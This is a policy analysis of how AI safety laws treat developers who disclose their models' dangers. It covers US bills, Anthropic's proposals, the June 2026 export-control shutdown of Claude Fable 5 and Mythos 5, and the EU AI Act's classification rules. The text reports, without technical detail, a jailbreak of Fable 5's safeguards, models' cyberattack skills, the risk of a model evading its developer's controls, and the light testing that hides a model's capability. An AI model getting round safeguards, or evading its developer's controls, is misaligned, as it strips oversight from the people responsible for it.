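| Who checks the developer's risk work | An auditor for large firms; also a licensed verifier for very large ones | Evaluators that certify themselves (draft) |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks (draft) |

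Both proposals define their scope by compute and money, so neither Larkfield's report nor Morrow's silence would affect whether the proposals apply. Anthropic describes the covered models as having "strong enough capabilities to pose catastrophic risks", but its criteria are training compute, revenue and spending. It suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train. Anthropic's current figures would already cover the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP model from the earlier example, which the FRONTIER Act would not cover. Both proposals also do better than California's law at covering a start-up that spends heavily but earns little, although the FRONTIER Act still requires some revenue.

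The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the Commerce Department to set thresholds that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking into account advances in efficiency. But when the department updates the thresholds, it may only raise them. It might well need to lower them, because better training methods let smaller models do more.

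#### Where capability comes back in

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer must publish a framework that identifies the "risk thresholds utilized by such developer" to judge whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer then assesses each model against its own thresholds.

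The problem of light testing recurs here, after scope has been decided. Suppose Larkfield and Morrow have each spent $2 billion on AI over three years, so both are large but not very large. Larkfield's framework sets its danger level at completing half the hazardous tasks within ten attempts, while Morrow's sets it at completing half on the first attempt. Larkfield's model reaches its firm's danger level and Morrow's does not.

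An outside auditor would not solve this problem. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that large developers need only be certified as following the framework they chose, while licensed verifiers examine whether very large developers' safety practices are adequate. The auditor could therefore truthfully confirm that both firms had followed their frameworks. The bill tells the Commerce Department to issue minimum requirements for these frameworks, and the department could use them to set the number of attempts and other test conditions, but it may not.

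Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the FRONTIER Act leaves developers to weigh costs and benefits themselves when deciding whether to release a high-risk model. The group gives the bill credit for letting the government halt deployment afterwards. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend development or deployment of any model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk.

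The bill handles verifiers' incentives better, because reporting a problem can protect their licenses. The Commerce Department must revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier approved turn out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. The verifier can keep its license if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

#### A developer's own findings as grounds for action

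Anthropic's June framework states that "self-assessment is not enough" and would require each covered developer to engage an independent evaluator. It also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which firms seek out the evaluator who will ask the least of them. To counter this, it proposes that agencies rate evaluators and perhaps assign the best ones at random.

But one option in the framework's enforcement section could penalize candor. To prevent abuse, it would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk and limit it to certain listed violations. One of these is that "the risk assessment and/or independent evaluation" found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards, so a developer's own assessment could be enough for the agency to act. If Larkfield concluded that its model posed such a risk, the agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases. The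 agency could do nothing about the risk from Morrow's model if Morrow and its evaluator concluded that there was no such risk, even if the agency's own staff were sure that Morrow was wrong.

Another option in the framework would hold models "of equivalent capabilities to the same standards". This wouldn't guarantee Larkfield equal treatment, because it permits different treatment on grounds related to a model's "evaluation record", and the two firms have different evaluation records. A ban on false statements wouldn't help much either, for the same reason that perjury law didn't in California. Larkfield's main protection is the mandatory evaluator, provided that it tests Morrow's model as hard as Larkfield tested its own.

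The October draft seems to weaken that protection. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the draft contains no standards or licensing for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that a developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but a cursory audit could miss the risk.

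The draft would also make it hard to stop a model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal judge who, Hashim notes, would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators.

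A high burden of proof protects developers from arbitrary officials, and Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company that the government had recently targeted. But the higher the burden, the more the government depends on developers that have already measured their models' capabilities and published the results. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator a developer picks would probably be the government's only source of information inside the firm. The department's lawyers could file Larkfield's own report as evidence against it, while they might have almost nothing to use against Morrow.

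In the statement Mowshowitz quotes, Cimino answered that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it shouldn't be so high that nobody does. He also said that Anthropic would make clearer that states can set standards for independent evaluators.

### Is it better for the government to run the test?

If a government agency gave every model the same tasks, the same tools and the same number of attempts, Larkfield and Morrow would get the same score, apart from chance, even if the test were mediocre. With one attempt per task, for example, the agency would wrongly clear both models, which is bad for safety but gives neither firm a reason to test less. A compulsory common test does more than any other design here to stop a firm from benefiting from not knowing what its model can do.

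The test would need to be compulsory, because a voluntary one still rewards firms that decline to take it. It would also need a capable tester. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI has proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, as the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models. An agency without enough staff and computers would have to delay releases or rush its work.

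An agency also has to know how to bring out a model's abilities, and it learns much of this from developers. Suppose Larkfield explains which tools and instructions raised its model's score from 35% to 60%, and Morrow offers no advice. If the agency uses Larkfield's methods only on Larkfield's model, it can penalize Larkfield for sharing them. It has to try the best known methods on every model, including methods that a rival supplied.

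There are good reasons to classify the tasks in a cyberattack benchmark, since a developer could train a model to fail them and a criminal could learn from them. Those reasons apply much less to the passing score or the number of attempts. Because the NSA keeps the threshold secret too, a developer can't tell how close its model is to it, and outsiders can't tell whether officials moved it against a firm they disliked. A firm that suspects they might do so has another reason not to disclose its concerns about its own models.

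A right to contest the result would help most if an appeal meant having a different team run the test again, because Larkfield's past warnings couldn't then count against it. If appeals were instead decided by arguments about what a model is for and how dangerous it is, the developer with the more reassuring documents would again have the advantage, as in the EU's rebuttal procedure.

Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, so even a well-designed version of the American test would leave much of the judgment to developers. The order provides no common test for whether a model can help with biological weapons or evade human control. For those dangers, a developer that tests thoroughly still risks being the only one with a bad result.

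## Was Anthropic restricted in June 2026 because it had warned about its own models?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In April the company had publicly warned about the cyberattack skills of an earlier Mythos model. Officials took no such action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had scored about as well as the earlier Mythos model in a British government test. These events resemble the hypothetical case of Larkfield and Morrow. Anthropic's warnings probably made things worse for it, but the government also had other reasons to act, and nobody has shown that a firm that said less about its risks would have avoided the restriction.

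### From the April warning to the July relaunch

On April 7, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The report, more than 200 pages long, disclosed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Largely because of these skills, Anthropic decided not to offer the model to the public and gave access only to selected partners that maintain important software, for defensive work. Anthropic's own safety framework did not require this restriction.

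In its April announcement, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low and said it hoped to offer models of this strength widely once it had better safeguards, according to a passage that the software developer and blogger Willison quoted. People often summarize the announcement more strongly, as a claim that the model was too dangerous to release.

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 had much stronger ones and went on general sale. The US and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a foreign policy think tank. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the US government the planned release date several times and that the government had not objected.

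Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

According to the source, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so, and at about 5:20 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

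On June 26 the government eased the ban, letting certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls entirely on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

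Anthropic announced four commitments at the same time. It will give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and will assign staff to help test them. It will promptly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It will also set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other developers on a shared voluntary standard. Some of this is new, and the rest continues work Anthropic was already doing. No statute requires any of it, but Anthropic would find these promises hard to abandon after having its best products switched off for nearly three weeks.

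### A letter addressed to one company

Export-control law mostly works through published rules and lists of goods and technologies that need a license. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can act faster by sending an *"is informed" letter*, which privately notifies a single company that a certain export now needs a license. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The department has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls" Directive*. It had never used one to cut off every foreigner in the world from a product.

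Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The letter imposed the license requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", as quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. It did not define a class of models by training compute, test score, or intended purpose, so it would not have covered an identical model sold by Morrow under another name.

An order that names only one firm can still be justified. A food agency names a single farm when it recalls that farm's lettuce, but it applies a contamination limit that every other farm also has to meet. The Commerce Department applied no general test that Anthropic's rivals would also have had to pass.

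The closest thing to a general rule came from an unnamed official, who told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that anything at that level or above would have to go through the administration. A threshold based on one company's product is difficult to apply, because other developers can't tell which of the product's skills count or how officials measured them. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the bureau could instead identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control based on them. Every developer would then face the same known threshold.

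#### Was the letter lawful?

The department cited two legal grounds. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a license where an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground clearly doesn't match the letter, which covered Canadians and Anthropic's own engineers.

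A more basic problem is whether using a model counts as receiving an export. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, they receive an answer, but the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) stay on the company's servers. The bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that those opinions are still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which it probably would not have needed to do if the department already had that power.

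For foreigners inside the United States, the department has to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as sending it to that person's home country. The government could argue that letting people use a model amounts to releasing it, because a rival can copy some of the model's skills by training another model on its answers. The Harvard Law Review essay makes a good counterargument based on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rule leaves out object code, even though skilled people can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Letting people use a model therefore probably shouldn't count as a deemed export just because they could copy it through its answers.

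In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal framework behind the government's case "at least" facially plausible. Some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology, which would support a control on those answers. It would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards couldn't reliably block such answers, which the two sides disputed. Courts also tend to defer to the government on national security.

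Anthropic did not challenge the letter in court during those weeks, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argues, among other things, that the order exceeds what the 2018 act allows. The government lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for the judge to cancel. There seems to be no public ruling, and whether access is an export may stay unresolved until the department imposes similar controls again.

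### How Anthropic's words may have counted against it

The most direct evidence comes from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science and technology advisers and formerly the administration's lead official on AI. On June 13 he accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he called this inconsistent for a company that presented itself as safety-first and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. He also argued that a jailbreak that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

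The second argument depends heavily on the word "cyberweapon". Even a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards is alarming if the model contains a cyberweapon, but it is an ordinary fault if Fable 5 is one of several models that are good at finding software flaws. Sacks used the more alarming description and attributed it to Anthropic.

Sacks's statement is weaker evidence of the government's motives than it looks. He presented it as a belief he formed after talking with people inside and outside government, so it is partly secondhand. He also wrote it the day after the letter went out. Pointing to Anthropic's inconsistency is an effective way to win a public argument, so he could have done it even if the inconsistency had not influenced the decision.

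A senior official gave a similar account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, complaining that Anthropic had not taken the request to fix the model seriously enough, given the expectations set before the release. A technology policy expert in Washington told the outlet that the administration will be tough on a company that leads the conversation on AI safety and then seems reluctant to address a safety concern. If the expert is right, officials held Anthropic to a higher standard because of its warnings, and a firm that had never discussed safety might have annoyed them less by hesitating in the same way.

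Anthropic's policy statements could also hurt it in court. Shortly before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of a model that third-party assessment found unacceptably risky. Amazon's report was arguably such an assessment, and the essay might hamper a lawsuit by Anthropic, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). A government lawyer would quote Amodei's support for blocking deployment but omit his request for protection against arbitrary and politically motivated decisions, which a private letter with no published standard doesn't provide.

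#### Could other models do the same?

If Fable 5 was no more dangerous than its rivals, the danger can't explain why only Anthropic received a letter. Anthropic tried to reproduce Amazon's findings with other models and reported that many less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own small Haiku 4.5.

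Anthropic had an interest in this result. But it showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. The White House had some support too. According to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site relaying Politico's reporting, a senior official said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. The two accounts are compatible, because the agency may have confirmed that the jailbreak worked on Fable 5 without trying the same tasks on GPT-5.5.

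Anthropic's comparison shows that this jailbreak gave users little they couldn't get elsewhere, but Fable 5's underlying model could still have been more dangerous than the others. Officials may have worried less about what Amazon's researchers got than about what someone more determined might get with a better method. That risk depends on how capable the model is without its safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on its expert-level cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The next-best model, GPT-5.4, passed 52.4%. The full set has 95 tasks, so even if all of them were expert-level, the gap between the top two would be fewer than three tasks. GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos,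 to complete a simulated multi-stage attack on a company's network, although nobody was defending the network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In its own trend report, the institute found that both models had substantially exceeded its earlier estimates of how fast cyber skills were growing.

These scores are for Mythos Preview, though, and the government restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The official told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set. That was doubtful if "Mythos" meant April's Mythos Preview, but it could easily have been true of June's Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model.

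The official's source therefore matters. The government had tested Fable 5 before its release and may have had private results showing that it was well ahead of GPT-5.5. In that case, the government acted on measurements and didn't need Anthropic's warnings. Or officials may have remembered that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model in April because of its cyber skills, while OpenAI had put GPT-5.5 on sale. They would then have treated what each company said about its own models as evidence of capability, and OpenAI would have benefited from saying less about a model that scored just as well.

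### Other reasons the government may have had

#### The claim that Anthropic refused to act

The administration says it sent the letter because Anthropic wouldn't cooperate. According to Sacks, officials asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

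People close to Anthropic dispute this. They told reporters that on the first call the company received a demand to take the models down within 90 minutes but no details of the threat, and that it never refused to fix anything. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was hard to reach that day. Nolan (2026) adds in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow, and that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told him this was a bad decision.

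Both accounts agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the models down and that it did not do so voluntarily. Not complying explains well why the request became an order, but not why the request went to Anthropic. GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, and there is no sign that anyone asked OpenAI to withdraw it. An obvious reason for the difference is that Amazon had reported a problem with Fable 5 and not with GPT-5.5. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new Anthropic model. If officials asked because of Anthropic's warnings, then the warnings led to the episode. Officials might equally have asked because the model was new and powerful, or because large American banks planned to use Mythos.

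Reporters have also found reasons for the restriction that are unrelated to how Anthropic responded. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group was already using the jailbreak, though the evidence is unclear and Anthropic says the White House never raised it. On June 12, an official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems. Fixing the jailbreak would not have met that condition, so this official at least seems to have feared the model's capabilities more than the particular jailbreak Amazon had found.

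The timing also counts against the idea that warnings alone caused the restriction. Anthropic published its account of Mythos Preview on April 7, and the government let it release Fable 5 two months later. Officials acted within a day of Amazon's report. They had less to restrict in April, though, because Anthropic was holding the model back itself.

#### The dispute with the Pentagon

By June the administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic for months. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", and the company declined because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February President Trump and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a "supply chain risk", which discourages government contractors from dealing with it.

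Anthropic sued in March and won in August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had acted illegally and could not impose sweeping penalties "based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A separate, narrower case was still pending in a federal appeals court at the time.

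The ruling makes it much more plausible that hostility also motivated the June letter. Hegseth celebrated the letter and wrote that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Sacks denied any connection. But Judge Lin ruled on the Pentagon's designation, not on the export controls, which came from a different department. Officials who had punished a company unfairly in February could still have had a real security concern in June.

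If retaliation does explain the letter, Anthropic was penalized mostly for criticizing the government's plans for AI, not for warning about its own models. A firm can criticize those plans without disclosing anything about its own model, although the two kinds of speech overlap somewhat here because Anthropic objected to harmful uses of its own products. A useful comparison would be a firm that fought the Pentagon over contract terms while keeping quiet about its models' dangers, but there doesn't seem to be one.

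#### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

Perhaps the best evidence against the candor explanation is the treatment of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organizations vetted by the government. OpenAI had been less outspoken about the dangers of its models and was on better terms with the Pentagon, with which it had agreed a deal within hours of the February action against Anthropic. If the government restricted its new model anyway, a firm could face a restriction without having warned the public or quarreled with officials.

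GPT-5.6 also fits the official's statement that models at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. On this reading, the government had a rough capability threshold in mind, and Anthropic crossed it before OpenAI did.

But officials treated the two firms differently. They asked OpenAI to delay a launch, and they ordered Anthropic to cut off a product that people were already using. OpenAI called its restriction a short-term step and expected wider availability within weeks. It also had a strong reason to agree, having just seen the order against Anthropic. Timing explains part of the difference, since a company can postpone a release much more easily than it can recall one.

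The request to OpenAI also came two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. By then the government was accused of singling out one company, and restricting OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was a good way to answer that charge. The request therefore shows that officials were willing to restrict a less outspoken firm in late June, but it is weaker evidence of what they would have done on June 12 if Amazon had found the same gap in an OpenAI model.

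OpenAI had also privately previewed its new models' capabilities to the government before launch, and a restriction followed. Mayer Brown describes the preview without naming the company. Officials might have discovered the same capabilities with their own tests, but the case suggests that private disclosure to the government does not protect a company from restriction.

### Were the warnings marketing?

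Some critics think that Anthropic's warnings were never candid. In their view, a company that calls its model too powerful for the public is advertising how powerful the model is. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an article in the business newsletter Stratechery, sympathizes with these critics and notes that Anthropic began selling a version of Mythos to the public only two months after holding the first one back. EFF, a digital rights group that condemned the export controls, also complains that Anthropic fed public anxiety about Mythos, and says regulators should cut through the hype.

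The British tests are strong evidence that Mythos Preview had unusual cyber skills, as Anthropic had warned, and the Stratechery author accepts that the company's cautious rollout may have been justified. The critics have a stronger case when they question how unusual the model was, because GPT-5.5 closely matched it. A company interested only in sales would probably have avoided safeguards like Fable 5's, which customers complained blocked too many harmless requests. But a warning can be both sincere and good for business, so evidence that it helped sales wouldn't show that it was false.

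The accuracy of Anthropic's warnings matters more here than the motive behind them. If Anthropic exaggerated, a restriction based on its warnings punished a boast, and few people would mind if companies boasted less. But if the warnings were accurate, such a restriction penalized useful information. Officials who rely on a company's statements instead of testing its models can't tell which they are doing. Rivals reading about the episode can't tell either, and will most likely conclude that they should be careful about describing their own models.

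Stratechery also asks why Anthropic would fight a government that was doing what the company claimed to want. Anthropic answered in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. That seems fair, because supporting such a process doesn't commit Anthropic to accepting a restriction imposed without one. The reply would have been more persuasive, though, if Anthropic had paused Fable 5 for a day or two while it looked into Amazon's report.

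### What would settle the question

These explanations can all be partly true. Most likely, officials were worried about a very strong new model, and Amazon's report gave them a reason to act at once. When Anthropic resisted, they turned their request into an order. Anthropic's past warnings and its quarrel with the Pentagon probably made officials less patient, but it is hard to say which mattered more. Government records could reveal much more.

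| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's warnings | Memos from before the letter cite the April system card or Amodei's essay as proof of danger | The memos rely on the government's own tests |
| A more capable model | Government tests from before June 12 put Mythos 5 well ahead of GPT-5.5 | The tests show little difference, or nobody compared the two |
| Refusal to cooperate | Notes of the calls show that officials described the problem and offered time to fix it | The notes show only a demand to shut down within 90 minutes |
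| The Pentagon dispute | Messages between officials connect the letter to the contract fight | The officials who prepared the letter had no contact with the Pentagon about it |

It would be especially useful to know whether anyone in government tried Amazon's technique on GPT-5.5 before June 12. If officials knew it produced the same results and still acted only against Anthropic, the jailbreak itself can't have been the reason. If nobody tried it, officials may have acted on the one report they had. It would also help to know whether the government asked Amazon to test any other company's models.

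Future cases could provide better comparisons. Suppose a company that is friendly with the administration and has never warned about its models releases one as strong as Mythos 5, and a researcher then finds a similar gap in its safeguards. If the government again demands a shutdown within hours, Anthropic's warnings probably weren't decisive. If it gives the company two weeks to fix the gap, either the warnings or the Pentagon dispute would look more important. Telling which would require another case, involving a company that had either warned about its models or fought with the Pentagon, but not both.

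Lawsuits sometimes uncover this kind of evidence. The Pentagon case depended on why the government had acted, so Judge Lin was able to conclude that the Pentagon wanted to make an example of Anthropic. The Legion lawsuit is less likely to reveal the Commerce Department's motives, because its central question is whether the department had the power to send the letter, regardless of its reasons.

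## When the law asks what a system is for, does the franker label cost more?

Some laws make a maker's description of its product part of the legal test, though no statute required officials to use Anthropic's description of its models against it in June 2026. In the United States, a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is a medical device, while one sold as pleasant company usually isn't. The EU's AI Act and California's rules on self-driving cars work in much the same way, and all three give firms a reason to choose the more modest label.

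Such rules have a good defense, which is that a maker's claims change how people use a product. Someone with depression may rely on a chatbot because its maker says it treats depression, so that maker ought to have to prove it. Regulators can also look past a disclaimer to what customers really do. The defense needs both points, because if regulators never look past the label, a firm can profit from a risky use as long as it doesn't mention it.

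A label can bring heavier legal duties without being the franker one. "Treats depression" and "drives itself" are boasts, and a firm that makes them without evidence isn't being candid. The law penalizes candor when two products serve the same use and only one maker admits it.

### The EU's high-risk class

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines "intended purpose" separately from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behavior. A provider can therefore foresee a use and write about it without intending it, which ought to protect firms that warn of misuse.

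The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may weaken that protection, perhaps by accident. The Act defines intended purpose partly by "promotional or sales materials and statements", which most naturally means statements made to sell something. The draft quotes this definition with an extra comma after "materials", so "statements" can be read on its own and could include a risk report. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which would follow the Act's wording, but national authorities are likely to consult them.

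#### Two routes into the class

The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two routes by which an AI system counts as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as an elevator or a medical device, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an outside safety assessment. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice. Annex III describes most of these uses with the phrase "intended to be used".

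Under the safety-component route, unlike Annex III, a system can be covered whatever purpose its provider states. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI omnibus, amended the Act in July. Under the new text, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A component also qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. Suppose a firm sells elevator-door software as a convenience feature that shortens waiting times. If a fault could close the doors on a passenger, the software gets the same classification as an identical product sold as a safety feature.

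#### The exemption a provider can claim for itself

A system on the Annex III list can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. It also has to meet at least one of four conditions. The provider must intend the system to

- perform a narrow procedural task,
- improve the result of something a person has already done,
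- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

All four depend on intent, and the law firm Freshfields describes the exemption as one that providers "self-declare". But a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, such as by predicting how well they will work or study. A provider therefore can't exempt a tool that scores university applicants by describing it as a filing aid. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the exemption should also be read narrowly, and requiring human involvement isn't enough to qualify for it.

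In the remaining gray area, a provider can lose the exemption by finding evidence that its tool influences decisions. Suppose Larkfield and Morrow, the two invented firms with identical models, each sell a tool that summarizes admissions essays for university staff without scoring anyone. Larkfield runs a trial and finds that staff change their minds about one applicant in six after reading a summary. This is good evidence that the tool materially influences decisions, so Larkfield now has a high-risk system. Morrow runs no trial, records in good faith that its tool only prepares files, and keeps the exemption for now.

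Providers that claim the exemption have to document their assessment before they sell the system, show it to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed ending the registration duty, but the European Parliament and Council kept it, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". They did shorten the form. The original version, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, required a short summary of why the system was not high-risk and the countries where it was on sale. The omnibus deleted both. Providers still have to name the condition they rely on, so the public can see which condition a firm claimed but not why the firm thinks it applies.

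The database also lists only firms that admit their system falls under Annex III. If Larkfield registers its essay tool as exempt and Morrow calls an identical tool a general writing aid that Annex III doesn't mention, Morrow registers nothing. The European Commission's *Article 80* page explains that authorities may use the database to choose which claims to check. They can then order a provider to comply, and can fine one that misclassified its system to avoid the rules. They have general powers to pursue Morrow too, but they would have to find it without the database. Only the franker firm takes on the burden of registering, though that burden is small.

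#### Systems that can do almost anything

It was long unclear how a law based on purpose would treat a general assistant with no specific purpose. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* set out the competing arguments in January 2025. Dessislava Savova, a partner at Clifford Chance, thought a provider could argue that it had not designed its system for high-risk uses and had only failed to prevent them. She added that a provider couldn't argue this if its documentation referred directly to such uses. On her reading, the franker label brought a heavier regulatory burden. Some providers responded by prohibiting high-risk uses in their license terms.

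By contrast, the Commission's draft of May 2026 treats a broadly useful system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote the excluded use. The provider has to state any limit "clearly, concretely, and coherently" across all materials. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high risk AI systems* likewise concludes that providers' descriptions have to match everywhere.

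Morrow's product page excludes no uses, so under the draft its system would be high-risk, even though the page doesn't mention schools. Larkfield's position depends on how it responds to the schools it has discovered using its system for admissions. If it prohibits that use in its terms, usage policy and sales pages, and reports that some schools have ignored the prohibition, it has a good case for staying out of the high-risk class, because the draft is aimed at providers whose materials provide for or promote a use, and warning about a use doesn't do either.

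This is better for Larkfield than *Regulating AI Agents* suggested in its summary, because the Commission judges foreseeability by what a system can do, and Morrow's system can do the same things. An unfriendly authority could still quote Larkfield's report as proof that school use was foreseeable. The Commission could fairly easily prevent this by adding a sentence saying that a warning about a use is not evidence of intending it.

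The draft may still change before the Commission adopts the final version, which it planned to do by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026). Nobody will test it in practice soon, because the omnibus delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III systems, to December 2027, and by a year for AI in regulated products. Most systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider might argue that a new sales pitch is not a new design. An authority could answer that the system was never exempt, because it only became high-risk when the pitch changed.

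#### A provider that rules out high-risk uses

A prohibition on high-risk uses also affects a provider's duties to customers who ignore the prohibition. Under Article 25, a customer that changes an ordinary system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's legal duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that firms often modify AI systems or apply them in new settings, so such changes are likely to be common.

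The original provider then has to help the new one. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the omnibus added duties to supply technical documentation, give access for testing, and tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes". It also introduced fines for breaking these duties. But none of this applies if the original provider has clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

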